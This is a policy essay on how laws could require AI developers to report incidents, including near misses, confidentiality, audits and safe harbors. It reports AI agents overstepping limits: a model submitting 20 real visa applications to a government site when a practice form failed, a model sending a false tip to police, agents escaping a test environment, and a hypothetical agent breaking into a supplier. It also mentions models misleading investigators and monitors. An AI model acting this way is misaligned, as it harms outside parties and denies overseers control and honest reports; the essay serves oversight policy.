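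### Tests and internal use

GovAI wants reporting to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The federal guidance partly does this. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

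A law that required reporting only after injury or major damage would have missed an incident that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

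Developers could reasonably object to reporting every test failure, because good tests are meant to make models fail, and the company that tested most thoroughly would look the most dangerous. The federal definition largely avoids this problem by counting only actions the model was not instructed to take. If a researcher tells a model to try to deceive its monitors, the resulting deception is not an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack but not to leave the test environment, so their escape would count.

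A developer that tests more will still tend to have more incidents, so developers should also report how much testing they do. Suppose one developer reports 20 incidents in a million agent runs and another reports 5 in 50,000. The first has four times as many incidents, but its incident rate is a fifth of the second's.

### How serious an incident must be

SB 53 covers most kinds of incident only if they cause injury or enormous damage. The federal guidance adds near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed once in an accident. A lower threshold also makes it harder to avoid reporting by staying below it, as power companies may have done when they shifted emissions to plants too small to report.

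Collecting near misses would produce a large number of reports, and NHTSA declined to collect them because of the burden. But an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to monitor. If 20 developers each recorded ten near misses a week, the regulator would receive 10,400 reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take about three full-time employees. Investigating one in twenty for a week each would take about twelve more. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a state could handle the volume if it sorted the reports well. Singer and colleagues list how to sort reports among the choices that California must make early.

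A developer could also avoid reports by not looking for near misses. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most a few days, because most of it came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip.

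Legislators need to regulate how companies keep and check their records. GovAI proposes that the law specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent. The federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its actions.

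### One breach under two rules

Suppose a California developer tests agents on servers in Oregon. On 10 February an agent finds an open connection to the internet but runs out of time before using it, and an engineer notices this in the logs on 12 February. On 1 March another agent uses the connection to break into a medical supplier in Ohio. The break-in causes $2 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The developer discovers it on 20 March.

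Under the first rule, developers must report incidents in tests run in California if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The second rule covers every developer that sells in California, wherever it runs its tests, and requires reports of near misses too. It gives the developer 72 hours to tell the regulator and any affected organisation, and 30 days to explain the cause. The regulator publishes a summary every quarter.

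| By this date | Place-based rule with a high threshold | Company-based rule that covers near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The regulator knows nothing | The regulator knows about the open connection |
| 23 March | The supplier knows only if it has noticed the intruder | The supplier and the regulator know about the break-in |
| 19 April | The regulator still knows nothing | The regulator knows the cause and the planned repairs |
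| July | The public and other developers know nothing | They can read summaries of both events |

The first rule doesn't require a report because the test took place in Oregon and the damage was too small. Legislators would have to change both conditions for the regulator to receive one. If they covered tests everywhere but kept the billion-dollar threshold, for example, the developer would still have nothing to report.

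Under the second rule, the regulator learns about the open connection two weeks before the break-in. An official might ask whether the company has closed the connection, or might leave the report unread among hundreds of others. The supplier is more certain to benefit, because it can secure its systems and warn its customers even if it never detected the intruder.

### Public or confidential reports

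California keeps incident reports confidential. Customers and researchers could learn from them if they were published, but some details could also help hackers or competitors. Developers raise the same concern about evaluation reports. A recent study of Anthropic by the non-profit METR shows how serious the problem can be.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training, staffing and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

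Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is plausible, because METR had seen how Anthropic divided its computing power between different kinds of training, which a rival might well want to copy. Tesla gave a similar reason for hiding its crash narratives.

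The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them.

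A confidential channel to regulators would address Anthropic's stated concern, because a regulator does not build competing models. METR could publish the redacted report and send the full one to regulators, who could then judge whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions and whether the company had redacted more than necessary.

Officials could also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under 2 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was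 to 2. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Under SB 53, developers already report to California confidentially, but they only have to send a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Legislators could require the full assessment and any outside review of it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead. A subpoena could produce more information, but Congress would have to issue one for each company.

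Confidential reporting has drawbacks even when regulators see everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and they can't improve on methods they never see. The public would have to trust officials' judgment as well as the company's. Companies may also doubt that officials will keep their secrets, because people in this field often change jobs. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

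A time limit on confidentiality could reduce the conflict. A training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years, and the regulator could then publish the full report. Until then, the law could guarantee outside evaluators the right, which METR had to negotiate, to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

### Common forms and shared reports

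A developer may soon have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Each could write its own form, or they could agree on a common one. They could also accept a report that the developer has already filed elsewhere. California can already approve a federal reporting standard as a substitute for its own, but that standard doesn't have to require developers to send California a copy, so the state might never see the reports.

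California's rules for self-driving cars are a better model because companies report crashes directly to the state, using the federal format. Companies have only one form to learn, and California doesn't depend on the federal government for its information.

The Hugging Face breach shows why it matters that governments share incident reports. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, while California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it there. If the EU and California had a sharing agreement, the EU could have passed the notification on. Countries without their own AI law could also benefit if regulators had to warn the government of any country where an AI agent had broken into a system. Even rival governments see some value in sharing. The White House, for example, has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

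There is little agreement on what a report should contain. Matias and Zhang warn that disclosure will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents. One company might describe an event as an escape from a test, while another might call it a network error. The federal guidance offers a start by separating control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Control incidents also exclude cases caused primarily by a hostile outsider's instructions.

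A common form could also become outdated quickly. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Regulators could reduce these problems by combining a few standard questions with a written account and revising the questions every year. In Tesla's crash reports, for example, only the written accounts revealed that remote operators had caused two of the crashes.

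### Who checks the reports

California has two new laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, with the criteria for choosing those organisations due by May 2027. If someone sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state registry and meet independence and reporting standards from 2029. Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an early version of the bill set minimum standards for audits under any state law, so the registry would be much more useful if legislators made some audits compulsory.

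The November recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Becerra supports the principle, saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. GovAI would also require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which EU rules do not require.

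METR's earlier work suggests that outside checks can find real problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's main objections was that a staff survey about the use of AI models was weak evidence about risk because of its sample, questions and framing. A reader without expertise could easily have found the survey reassuring.

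Counting redactions is a poor way to judge these checks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October without redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's November assessment had far more material redacted, partly because METR had seen far more.

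Keeping evaluators independent is harder. A company that chooses its evaluators can favour lenient ones, and evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. The state could go further by assigning evaluators from the new registry, although few people have the necessary skills. Cotra doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet, since companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove. Until they do, evaluators will probably learn more by investigating freely than by following a checklist.

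### Rewarding candour and punishing silence

A candid incident report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that such a report would be as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies and people reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

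Legislators could increase fines or protect companies that report promptly. GovAI recommends piloting a "safe harbor", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. A calculation shows how the two methods can work together. Suppose that an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost business if the details came out, and that there is a 20 percent chance of discovery if the company stays silent. Suppose also that the fine for silence is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. The other figures are invented.

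| | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5 million | 0.2 × (5 + 1) = $1.2 million |
| Protection that covers $4 million of the cost | $1 million | 0.2 × (5 + 1) = $1.2 million |

Without protection, silence is much cheaper than reporting, and the fine would have to exceed $20 million to change that. The existing fine is just enough if companies have protection. Raising the chance of discovery would also help, but without protection it would have to go from 20 percent to more than 83 percent. Evaluators, secure logs and whistleblowers can all increase that chance. As with the trial reporting law, a fine may have little effect if companies never expect to pay it.

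Protection could also let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting an incident. Victims would be right to object if a report stopped them from proving what happened. Legislators could protect the report but leave the company's logs and witnesses available to a court, and could deny protection to companies that acted recklessly. These limits would reduce the benefit of reporting, so the fine for not reporting would have to be higher. A company should also lose its protection if it reports a failure and then doesn't fix it. GovAI would require developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that developers carry them out.
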